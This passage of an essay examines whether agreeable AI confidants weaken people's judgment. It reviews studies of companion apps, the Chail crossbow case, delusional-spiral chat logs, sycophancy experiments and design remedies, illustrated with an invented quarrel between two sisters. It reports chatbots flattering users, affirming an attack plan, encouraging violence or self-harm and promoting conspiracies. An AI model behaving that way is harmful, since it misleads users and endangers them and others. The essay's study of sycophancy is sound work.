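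All of these answers came from a single survey, so Zhang and colleagues went back to the same users about a year later. Of the 1,182 people first surveyed, 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. People who had used the app more intensively at the start tended to confide in it more a year later, but people who had confided more at the start did not go on to use it more. This is some evidence against the idea that confiding draws people in.

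At the second survey, the people who used chatbots most intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being, but these links were weak. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person and, through that, about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being.

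Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that AI companions displace human company. But they asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. Some heavy users may have seen few people before they started using the app. The sample had also changed between surveys. Most of the people who dropped out had left the website where the researchers recruited them, and those who returned had been less happy and had used the app less intensively at the start than those who did not.

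### When lonely people choose the apps

Companion-app users could be lonelier than non-users even if the apps had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to download them. Suppose a town has 100 lonely people and 100 who are not lonely. If 30 of the lonely people and 10 of the others download a companion app, and it doesn't change how lonely anyone is, 75% of users will be lonely (30 of 40), compared with 44% of non-users (70 of 160).

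Following the same people for a year lets researchers account for how happy each person was at the start, but not for everything that happens during the year. Someone whose marriage ends in that time may see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the divorce. The randomised French trial is stronger evidence that AI itself can do harm, so selection probably explains only part of the link.

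Fisher (2026) discusses a study by the Rithm Project in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* and argues that young people's social circumstances may matter as much as their use of AI. The same is probably true of accountability, since someone who has just moved to a new city may have no critical friend to lose. The surveys suggest that most people who confide in AI are more like Hannah, who has such a friend in Martin.

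### Happiness is a poor measure of judgment

None of the surveys or Character.AI studies measured how well people judged anything. Zhang and colleagues used six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support. In the week-long experiment described earlier, Julian De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness. These measures don't show whether a person judges a quarrel fairly or blames the other person for everything.

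In the Elon survey, 53% of AI companion users said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Most (71%) agreed that it gives them good advice, while 35% thought it sometimes agrees with them too much. But people tend to rate replies higher when the replies take their side, so some satisfied users may have received advice that was pleasant rather than good.

Self-reports of no harm have the same weakness. Gottfried and colleagues found that few Americans think chatbots affect their relationships, and the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. Hannah might say the same. She would probably blame the loan for her estrangement from Beth, and might not consider that a different listener could have stopped her from sending the message.

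A survey could measure something closer to judgment by asking people whether anyone disagreed with them before they acted in their last serious quarrel. Comparing the answers of heavy and light AI users would show whether heavy users heard fewer objections, though it would not prove that AI caused any difference.

### A plan to attack the Queen

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, a teenager carrying a loaded crossbow, in a private part of the grounds of Windsor Castle. A Replika character had affirmed his plan to attack the Queen. In February 2023, he pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, according to *R v Jaswant Singh Chail* by the law blogger obiterj (2023). Mr Justice Hilliard gave his sentencing remarks that October (Central Criminal Court, *R -v- Chail*, 2023).

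Chail's case shows that a companion app could respond approvingly to a plan to kill someone. His guilty pleas established what he did, but not what he would have done without Replika. Someone already set on an attack may look for a listener who will approve of it.

A friend who heard about the crossbow might have argued with Chail, and might also have told his family or called the police. People who plan something terrible have good reason to expect this, which may be why they don't tell their friends.

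### Delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom died by suicide. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general assistant rather than a companion app.

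The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so the researchers had an AI label them using 28 categories. On a sample that people also labelled, the AI's labels matched the human majority about 78% of the time. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that AI was sentient. The chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages.

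Moore and colleagues put the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include replies that summarise what the user has just written, which a good listener also does. These summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbot's messages.

The replies to dangerous messages are clearer evidence of missing pushback. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of its replies. The paper gives both 17% and 33% as the share in which it encouraged the user. After the 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. Few friends would encourage violence or self-harm, and even one reply that does so can cause serious harm.

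This study comes closer to measuring judgment than any other research on users, because a delusion is a severe failure of judgment. But the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so they can't show that flattery makes delusions more likely. GPT-4o might have flattered thousands of other users just as much without any of them becoming deluded. Some of the 19 users may also have been unwell before they started using the chatbot, and the study had no official diagnoses.

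A sample of 19 volunteers also can't show how common such cases are, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they may be rare. They cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This makes it less likely that the problem exists only in news stories, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many people were using chatbots.

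Collections of severe cases can also miss smaller harms, because people come forward only if they or their families notice that something has gone wrong. Hannah would have had no reason to send her chat to the researchers, since it was short, contained nothing delusional, and left her feeling better. In the Elon survey, 77% of AI companion users often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 73% felt confident. Some of them probably had good reason to feel that way, but others may have just sent a message like Hannah's.

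## Is a private AI confidant like an echo chamber?

An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly hear views like their own. The idea is that people choose sources that agree with them, hear their own opinions repeated, and become more extreme. An agreeable AI confidant clearly repeats its users' opinions, and many users choose it partly for that reason. It is less certain whether the AI makes them more extreme. Unlike an ordinary echo chamber, it doesn't include other people.

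Writers usually apply the term "echo chamber" to news and social media. Kte'pi (2021) connects it with the volume of available media, which makes it easier for people to pick what they read and watch. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* extends the term to chatbots, describing a loop in which a user shares a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user comes back with a bolder version. But these three steps don't always occur together. For example, someone can read the same newspaper for forty years and keep the same moderate opinions.

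### How like-minded groups become more extreme

When people who already agree discuss an issue, they tend to move further in the direction they were leaning, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked small groups of residents from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in anonymous ratings.

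Psychologists have two main explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. Members hear new arguments for their own side and few for the other. They also compare themselves with the rest of the group and want to seem at least as committed. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

A chatbot can easily supply one-sided arguments, but it probably creates less pressure to look committed than a group does, since people worry less about what an AI thinks of them. In this respect, Hannah might be safer with a chatbot than in a group chat with three friends who dislike Beth, where each person could sound a little more outraged than the last.

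### Mixed results from social media

Researchers disagree about how common echo chambers are online. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies and found that results depend partly on how researchers define and measure echo chambers. Studies of who connects with whom on social media tend to find them, while surveys and studies of everything people read and watch tend not to, because most people also get information elsewhere.

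Even where people see mostly agreeable content, reducing it may not change their views. *Like-Minded Sources On Facebook Are Prevalent But Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, the researchers cut the content that some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about the other party.

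Hearing from opponents can backfire. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues reported an experiment in which they paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from the other side of politics. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats could have been due to chance.

These results are a reason not to assume that agreement always makes people extreme or that disagreement always moderates them, but they are weak evidence about confidants. The participants had held their political views for years and could hear about politics from many other sources, whereas Hannah had decided to cut off her sister only a few hours earlier. The posts in Bail's experiment also came from strangers who were not replying to anything the reader had said, while Martin would be answering Hannah's own reasons.

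### Other people in the room

A chatbot's answers may be more convincing than a political post that has to suit thousands of readers, because the chatbot replies to one person's exact account. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Sundar points out that such answers seem tailored because they are so specific to the user's question.

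Even Hannah's most loyal friends would have their own interests and reputations. One might work with Beth. Another might dislike the word "parasite" because she took two years to repay a loan from her own brother. Any of them could show the group's messages to Beth, which might make everyone more careful about what they write. A chatbot has only Hannah's version of events, and nobody else sees the conversation, so nobody can correct either of them.

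Privacy can also help by making it easier to change one's mind. If Hannah tells four friends that she is finished with Beth, she may feel she has to defend the decision the next time she sees them. If she tells only a chatbot, she could change her mind by morning without explaining herself to anyone, provided she hasn't already messaged Beth.

Echo chambers on social media also tend to sort people into camps with shared opinions. An agreeable chatbot instead goes along with each user's own view, so the sisters could each become surer of being right after talking to the same product.

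### What agreeable chatbots do to political opinions

The most direct test of the comparison is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then repeated the ratings. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate people's views and another to question them. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

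*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. So the clear harm, at least on politics, came from a chatbot that was more agreeable than the ordinary product.

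This experiment is better evidence that agreement itself can have an effect than Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, because it had a control group, which theirs lacked. The agreeable and disagreeable chatbots each moved people by a similar amount, in opposite directions.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect in their three-week trial. People in the political experiments saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which could make it hard for them to notice they are in an echo chamber.

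The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether facts or validation caused the change. Some chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated or challenged the user. Agreeable chatbots made people more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but had little effect on people's opinions. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a later experiment on ranked-choice voting, fits this pattern. Its 2026 abstract reports that one-sided information had a strong effect on attitudes and that a flattering tone had a smaller one.

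The same process occurs in like-minded groups, where new arguments seem to matter more than wanting to fit in. It may be weaker in a family quarrel. A chatbot can find dozens of facts about gun control that Hannah has never heard, but its only information about her sister Beth is what Hannah has typed. It can still make general claims, such as that people who exploit generosity rarely stop on their own, and Hannah might treat these as facts about Beth.

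### An agreeable chatbot that brought people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is the strongest evidence against comparing a private AI confidant to an echo chamber, because it found that an ordinary chatbot brings people's choices closer together. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or judging a public policy. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to an AI. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. It significantly widened the gap in only one task, and its effect on moral tasks was not clearly different from its effect on the others.

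This surprised most experts. Of 249 researchers who made forecasts, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions some things the user had not considered. In tasks with a correct answer, chatbot users were somewhat more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations). Participants also found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, so people may want agreement only up to a point.

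The result is compatible with the gun control experiments, in which an ordinary chatbot also did no clear harm to people's opinions. But in the 30 tasks, the participants and the AI all read the same neutral description of each decision. Hannah wrote her own description of her quarrel and left out "no rush, whenever you can." An AI can raise considerations a user has missed only if it has some way of knowing about them.

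### Counting the same opinion twelve times

Repeated agreement could mislead even a careful person who mistakes it for new evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the belief is true / chance of this reply if it is false)

Suppose Hannah thinks it is 50% likely that Beth took advantage of her, which is odds of 1 to 1. She assumes an honest listener would side with her 60% of the time if Beth did and 40% of the time if Beth did not, so each agreeing reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). If the chatbot would agree whatever Beth had done, its agreement is equally likely in both cases and should not change her odds.

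| Agreeing replies | Odds if she treats each as independent evidence | Her belief | What she should believe if it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 50% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% | 50% |

After twelve replies from the AI, Hannah is almost certain, though she has learned nothing about Beth. Agreement among twelve friends who reached the same conclusion separately would be much better evidence, but only if they had not all heard the story from Hannah.

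The 60% and 40% come from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which simulated conversations of 100 exchanges between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The user is more likely to voice the opinion she currently believes. A chatbot that always flatters her supports whatever she says, which makes her more likely to say it again. Half of the simulated users became 99% sure of something false when talking to this chatbot, compared with almost none when the chatbot was impartial.

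Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies on simulated users. A chatbot that could state only facts misled fewer users, but it could still mislead them by choosing which facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them helped a good deal, and the most flattering chatbots then became less dangerous than moderately flattering ones because users noticed the pattern. In the experiment with real people described earlier, warnings hardly changed how right people felt. Unlike the simulated users, real people probably don't know exactly how to discount flattery.

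The model shows that such a spiral can happen without any stupidity or illness, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the percentages for convenience, and real people seem to move more slowly, gaining about 4 points of certainty from a whole conversation about gun control. Chatbots also don't agree with everything. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test in which users kept insisting on a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. But a chatbot can't check whether Beth is selfish the way it can check how many sides a square has.

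*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studies the same mistake with a well-known puzzle. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to work out the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" can see many examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, without discovering that the real rule is much broader, perhaps any rising numbers. An AI that picks examples to fit the user's guess will make the user more confident but no closer to the answer. Similarly, Hannah would learn little from further examples of Beth being selfish, but an example that didn't fit, such as the hospital driving, would teach her more.

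### AI that argues back

AI can also weaken false beliefs, even some strongly held ones. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence tailored to their reasons. A comparison group discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later.

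In 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their criteria for including participants inconsistently and that an error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses cover 2,044 people and still show a fall of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist who led the Facebook experiment, said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

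Other studies by overlapping teams found similar effects. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Those who had denied the result most strongly changed their minds the most. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found reduced belief among people who endorsed such theories. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

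So even if people don't fear an AI's judgment enough to prepare for it, its objections can still change their minds.

But the AI had instructions to argue against the theories, and a persuasive AI can also argue for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions substantially changed people's beliefs. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and afterwards they trusted AI more. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

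An instruction like that would help Hannah less. Her chatbot told her that it is painful when relatives take advantage of generosity, which is true. The problem was applying this to Beth, and the chatbot could not have learned about the hospital appointments or the lost shifts from any public record.

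## How could an assistant be designed to keep the check?

Developers have several ways to make a chatbot push back more, and some of them change its replies a great deal in tests. Researchers know much less about how to get people to prepare for a chatbot's judgment or take their problems back to their friends. Most ideas for doing either are still proposals.

| Design | Part of the check | Evidence |
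|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Pushback | Tested on replies, with large gains |
| Raising the absent person's view | Pushback | Tested on replies, with large gains |
| Turning statements into questions | Pushback | Tested on replies, with large gains |
| Rewriting the user's story in the third person | Pushback | Tested on replies, with mixed results |
| Asking for reasons before giving an opinion | Expected judgment | Proposed |
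| Asking what a named friend would say | Expected judgment | Proposed |
| Checking in later | Expected judgment | Tested for career goals, not for judgment |
| Suggesting whom to tell and helping to prepare | Human contact | Proposed |
| Sharing a chat with the other person | Human contact | Users' own reports |
| Alerting a trusted contact | Human contact | In use for self-harm only |

Even for the designs they have tested, researchers measured whether the replies improved but not whether the people who read them judged any better.

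### Training a model to consider the other person

A chatbot may side with the user partly because nobody else is in the conversation. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by having a model represent the views of people who were missing. Given a description of a conflict, the model picks three people affected by the conflict and writes ten possible replies. It then predicts whether each of those people, and the user, would find each reply acceptable. Training makes the model favor replies that everyone would accept over replies that anyone would reject. In Hannah's case, a simulated Beth would presumably reject a reply that endorsed cutting her off.

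The researchers trained four fairly small open models this way and reported these results:

| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed statements of harmful intent | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Cleared people Reddit had judged in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Cleared both sides of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Gap from the human endorsement rate on everyday advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |

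These are large gains, but a third of the people in the wrong were still told they weren't. The training also made the main model studied more likely to blame people whom Reddit had cleared. An imagined Beth could object to being called a parasite but couldn't mention her lost shifts.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral. It took an explicit position in 0.6% of its replies to statements of harmful intent, compared with 85.5% for the model trained on imagined vetoes. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and didn't mention the girlfriend, while the other model called the cheating a betrayal of trust. A user could easily take the neutral reply as permission, so training a chatbot to have no opinions is a poor way to restore pushback.

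Anthropic based its training examples on the ways users get Claude to give in, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. A second copy of Claude graded the replies. In one later test, a user asked whether some text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 still said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The Opus reply is closer to what a friend does, because it made a connection the user had missed between the question and their own earlier remarks.

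Some newer models may already judge users about as strictly as they judge strangers. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed four models conflicts from Reddit, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of somebody else's behaviour. A score of 0.5 means the model assigned the same blame on balance in both versions, and a higher score means it blamed the person less when that person was the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56.

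This is encouraging, but both versions of each conflict came from the same person's account, so a model could score a perfect 0.5 and still accept everything Hannah wrote about Beth.

### Changing the question

An easier approach is to change the prompt instead of the model. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten matching assertions. Some were plain statements, and others began with phrases like "I believe" or "I am convinced". They gave all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models score the replies for sycophancy.

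Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and they became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain. The researchers then told the models to turn each assertion into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model rewrote the assertion and the answering model received only the question.

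Users can do this themselves. Hannah could type "Did Beth take advantage of me?" instead of "Beth took advantage of me." But angry people rarely think to phrase an accusation as a question, so a developer would probably have to build the step in. The method may also work less well on Hannah's long account than on the short, general claims used in the test, because turning one sentence into a question would leave the rest unchanged.

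Rewriting the user's story in the third person has worked less well. In *ELEPHANT*'s test on posts whose writers were in the wrong, GPT-4o offered emotional validation more often than humans did, and the rewriting cut that gap from 76 percentage points to 32. But GPT-4o became slightly more likely to accept the writer's framing, and it still cleared both sides in 35% of conflicts, down from 40%. Llama-70B did not improve on that measure. Some models still addressed the writer as "you". Dubois and colleagues also found only a small benefit from a similar change. If the newest models already give the same verdict whether a story is told in the first or third person, as Isley and colleagues found, this method has little left to correct.

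*ELEPHANT* also tested plain instructions, but telling models to be less validating "when it is appropriate" tended to make them validate nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives did more to stop it from accepting doubtful premises. On everyday advice, it accepted them less often than humans did. However, the paper warns that people with a painful problem may not want two opposing answers.

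Accepting doubtful premises has been the hardest habit to change by training. When the researchers trained a small model specifically to question them, it hardly improved. They suggest that chatbots ask follow-up questions instead. If a user writes "I really think I can do this job," the chatbot could ask about the user's qualifications. But today's models are poor at judging when to ask, and a chatbot that demanded evidence for everything would be tiresome.

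### Making people prepare

Better replies come too late to affect how a person prepares. To prepare differently, Hannah has to expect a question before she has settled on an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning labels did little, and they propose that chatbots could interview users about their situation before offering validation, but they have not tested this. The ideas below go further and are inferred from findings about human audiences. People worry less about an AI's opinion, so the effects could be much weaker or absent.

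The first design has the chatbot ask for the user's reasons before giving any opinion. This would make it more like the audience in Tetlock's 1989 experiment whose views the participants did not know. A chatbot that opens with sympathy for one side reveals its view immediately. If it asked Hannah how she had reached her decision and did not reveal which way it leaned, she would have less to conform to.

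Asking "Why are you right to cut her off?" invites defensive bolstering, whereas asking "What did you and Beth agree about repayment?" directs the user to the facts behind her decision. But she has already written the message, so the questions may come after she has committed herself. They would help most if she opened the chatbot before writing.

Hiding a leaning also works only if users can't guess it. Someone who has had two hundred warm replies will expect another, however carefully it begins. The assistant would have to disagree often enough, and for good enough reasons, that users stopped assuming it would agree. It couldn't object every time, because that would be just as predictable.

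A chatbot could also ask the user what a particular friend would say, an idea borrowed from the experiments on self-distancing and imagined audiences. It should probably ask Hannah to answer for Martin instead of answering for him, since it has never met him. Her answer would also show whether she could still imagine his objections.

Of these ideas, later check-ins have the best evidence, but the career-coaching trial used them to help people reach goals rather than to check their judgment. Asking Hannah whether she had sent the message yet could press her to carry out a bad plan. Asking her a month later how the decision had turned out, and whether she would make it again, would be more useful. The forecasting study found a small benefit from making people answer for results, but this might not carry over to family decisions.

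If the chatbot asked about the other person's side every time, Hannah might start to look for it before she opened the app, much as she searched her messages because she knew Martin. Nobody has tested this effect either. A study would need to track whether the first message people write in each conversation becomes more balanced over several months.

### Bringing in other people

An assistant cannot find out why Beth went to Portugal, but Hannah can ask her. *ASIDE* (2026) describes a tool that helps two people in a conflict reflect on it together as observers. It cites a 2018 paper by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, which argues that understanding another person accurately requires getting their perspective from them, not just imagining it. This limits every method in which a model or a user imagines what the absent person thinks.

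The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to suggest somebody to talk to. It could ask Hannah who knows both sisters and what she would want to find out from that person. Surveys suggest that most people who confide in AI have friends, so there would often be someone to suggest. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking personal guidance mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The true share could be higher, since others may have done so without mentioning it.

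If the chatbot helps Hannah prepare for that conversation by turning her complaints into a persuasive speech, Martin will hear a better case against Beth and may find it harder to spot what is missing. Listing the questions he is likely to ask and leaving her to find the answers would be more helpful. Even good preparation might leave her feeling that she has discussed the quarrel enough, as people did after talking to an agreeable AI. No trial appears to have tested whether either kind of preparation makes people more likely to confide in a friend.

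In a shared chat, the other person can correct the story directly. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) reports on couples who used a chatbot together. Some said it let them step back in tense moments and see the issue more broadly, and some thought it could be more impartial than a human mediator. Participants also said it encouraged them to acknowledge each other's feelings instead of arguing over who was right. These are impressions from couples who were willing to sit down together, and Hannah and Beth were not willing to do that on the night of the quarrel.

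The clearest example in a released product is meant for emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, released from May 2026, that lets an adult name another adult as a contact. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff review the case before any alert goes out. The alert gives the general reason for concern but includes no part of the chat.

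This feature could alert a friend to a crisis they would otherwise know nothing about. It doesn't help with ordinary bad decisions, and extending it to them would be alarming. Few people would confide in a chatbot that might text Martin about a family quarrel. But the suggested conversation starters could help someone like Hannah even without the alert, because they leave her to decide whether to tell anyone.

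### Three replies to Hannah

Suppose Hannah types her account at eleven at night, leaves out "no rush, whenever you can," and asks for help with the message to Beth.

An agreeable assistant might reply: "I'm so sorry. You were generous, and Beth took advantage of that. You have every right to protect yourself. Here's a firmer version of your message." This reply accepts her account of Beth's motives, approves of her decision and makes it easier to carry out. Nothing in it would prompt her to look at the old messages.

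A neutral assistant might reply: "Money can put a strain on families. You may feel used, and Beth may feel that nobody noticed how much she did for your mother. Some people would take a break from the relationship and others would talk first. Only you can decide. Here's a clearer version of your message." This is better because it includes Beth's side. But it treats cutting off a sister as one of several reasonable options without first asking Hannah anything. Hannah still gets her draft and could have sent it by twenty past eleven.

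An assistant built on the ideas above would take longer. It might start by saying, "That sounds like a horrible phone call, and I can see why the holiday stung. Before I tell you what I think, what did you two agree about paying the money back? It may be worth checking your messages." The first sentence acknowledges her feelings without judging Beth. The question is about a fact that bears on the decision, and it comes before she knows what the assistant thinks. If she scrolls back and finds "no rush," she will have done the checking on the first night that she would otherwise have done during the week before seeing Martin.

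It could then ask, "Is there someone who knows you both? What would they want to know?" Hannah thinks of Martin and the hospital driving. She may also uncomfortably remember the word "parasite". The assistant has not accused her of anything, so she has less reason to defend herself.

The assistant waits until then to give an opinion: "I've heard only your side, and neither of us knows how Beth paid for the trip. But you told her there was no rush, and she's repaid half. I don't think that shows she was using you, and I think cutting her off tonight would be a mistake." This reply pushes back with reasons, admits what the assistant doesn't know, and avoids the vagueness that people can take for approval. If Hannah argues, the assistant should change its mind if she offers a new fact, such as a broken promise to repay by June, but not if she only repeats that Beth is selfish.

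The assistant might end by saying, "You're seeing Martin on Saturday. Would you keep the draft until then? If you want to write to Beth tonight, I can help you say that you're angry and need a few days." Waiting gives Martin a chance to hear about the quarrel before Hannah has sent a message that she then feels she has to defend. Offering to help with a shorter message leaves the choice with her and gives her something she can send at eleven at night without ending the relationship.

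This conversation could fail at any point. Hannah might answer, without checking, that they had agreed on a year, or she might paste the draft into another chatbot. The reply is also invented, and nobody has compared it with the other two. A fair trial would randomly assign people who are in a quarrel to one of the three or to no AI, and record what they looked up, whom they told and what they finally sent.

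### Objections to an assistant that challenges people

Many people would find such an assistant preachy. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave a chatbot that opposed their views a lower average trust score (4.56) than one that reinforced them (5.17) or one that gave a balanced account (5.49). Some praised the opposing chatbot for its reasoning, but three found it pushy or rigid, and two complained that it changed its opinion when questioned.

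Tone can solve part of this problem. Isley and colleagues asked 200 people to compare pairs of replies telling someone they were in the wrong. One reply in each pair was a more "receptive" rewrite of the other, meaning it showed an understanding of the person's view while still disagreeing. When the originals were Reddit comments, people rated the receptive versions 1.50 points higher on a 7-point scale and thought the person would be more likely to listen to them. When the originals came from AI models and were already more tactful, the gain was only 0.13 points. But the participants were judging criticism of a stranger, and might have liked tactful criticism less if it had been aimed at them.

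Making a chatbot's tone gentler can also make it favour the user more. An instruction to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score for favouring the user from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model first wrote down its judgment and then rewrote the reply to be more receptive, the score was 0.48. Gemini showed the same pattern. Developers can therefore make a chatbot kinder without making it more agreeable if they have it form a judgment before adjusting the tone.

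In the same study, rewriting human comments to be more receptive raised their scores on current tests of social sycophancy, even though the verdict stayed the same in about 98% of cases. A company that trained a chatbot to minimize those scores might make it rude rather than honest.

A harder problem is deciding whose standards the assistant should apply. Most tests treat Reddit's verdict as correct. But when Reddit's top comment and an AI model had both blamed the writer, Isley and colleagues' participants thought the writer was not in the wrong 27% of the time. Reddit's users are also a poor guide to what families owe each other in Lagos or Seoul. Having a model imagine the stakeholders doesn't remove the problem, because it may fill in the absent person with stereotypes, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge.

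Tests that compare a model's verdicts on both sides of a quarrel, or on a user and a stranger, don't require anyone to choose a moral code. But a model can pass both tests and still apply one culture's rules to everyone. This is a good reason for an assistant to ask questions rather than give verdicts where customs differ. Asking Hannah "What would your mother expect of you both?" lets her supply the standard, and she may still notice that she has not met it.

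Adults are also entitled to make their own mistakes. Hannah may have reasons for ending the relationship that she doesn't want to explain to software. Winecoff (2025), in *Artificial Sweeteners*, describes a proposal from researchers at Harvard and the University of Montréal for "antagonistic AI", which would confront users and disagree with them, ideally with their consent. Winecoff warns that people may leave an assistant that seems to be picking a fight. Consent is a sensible condition, and a setting that users can turn on or off would provide it. But the people who most want agreement are the least likely to turn it on, so the default matters a great deal.

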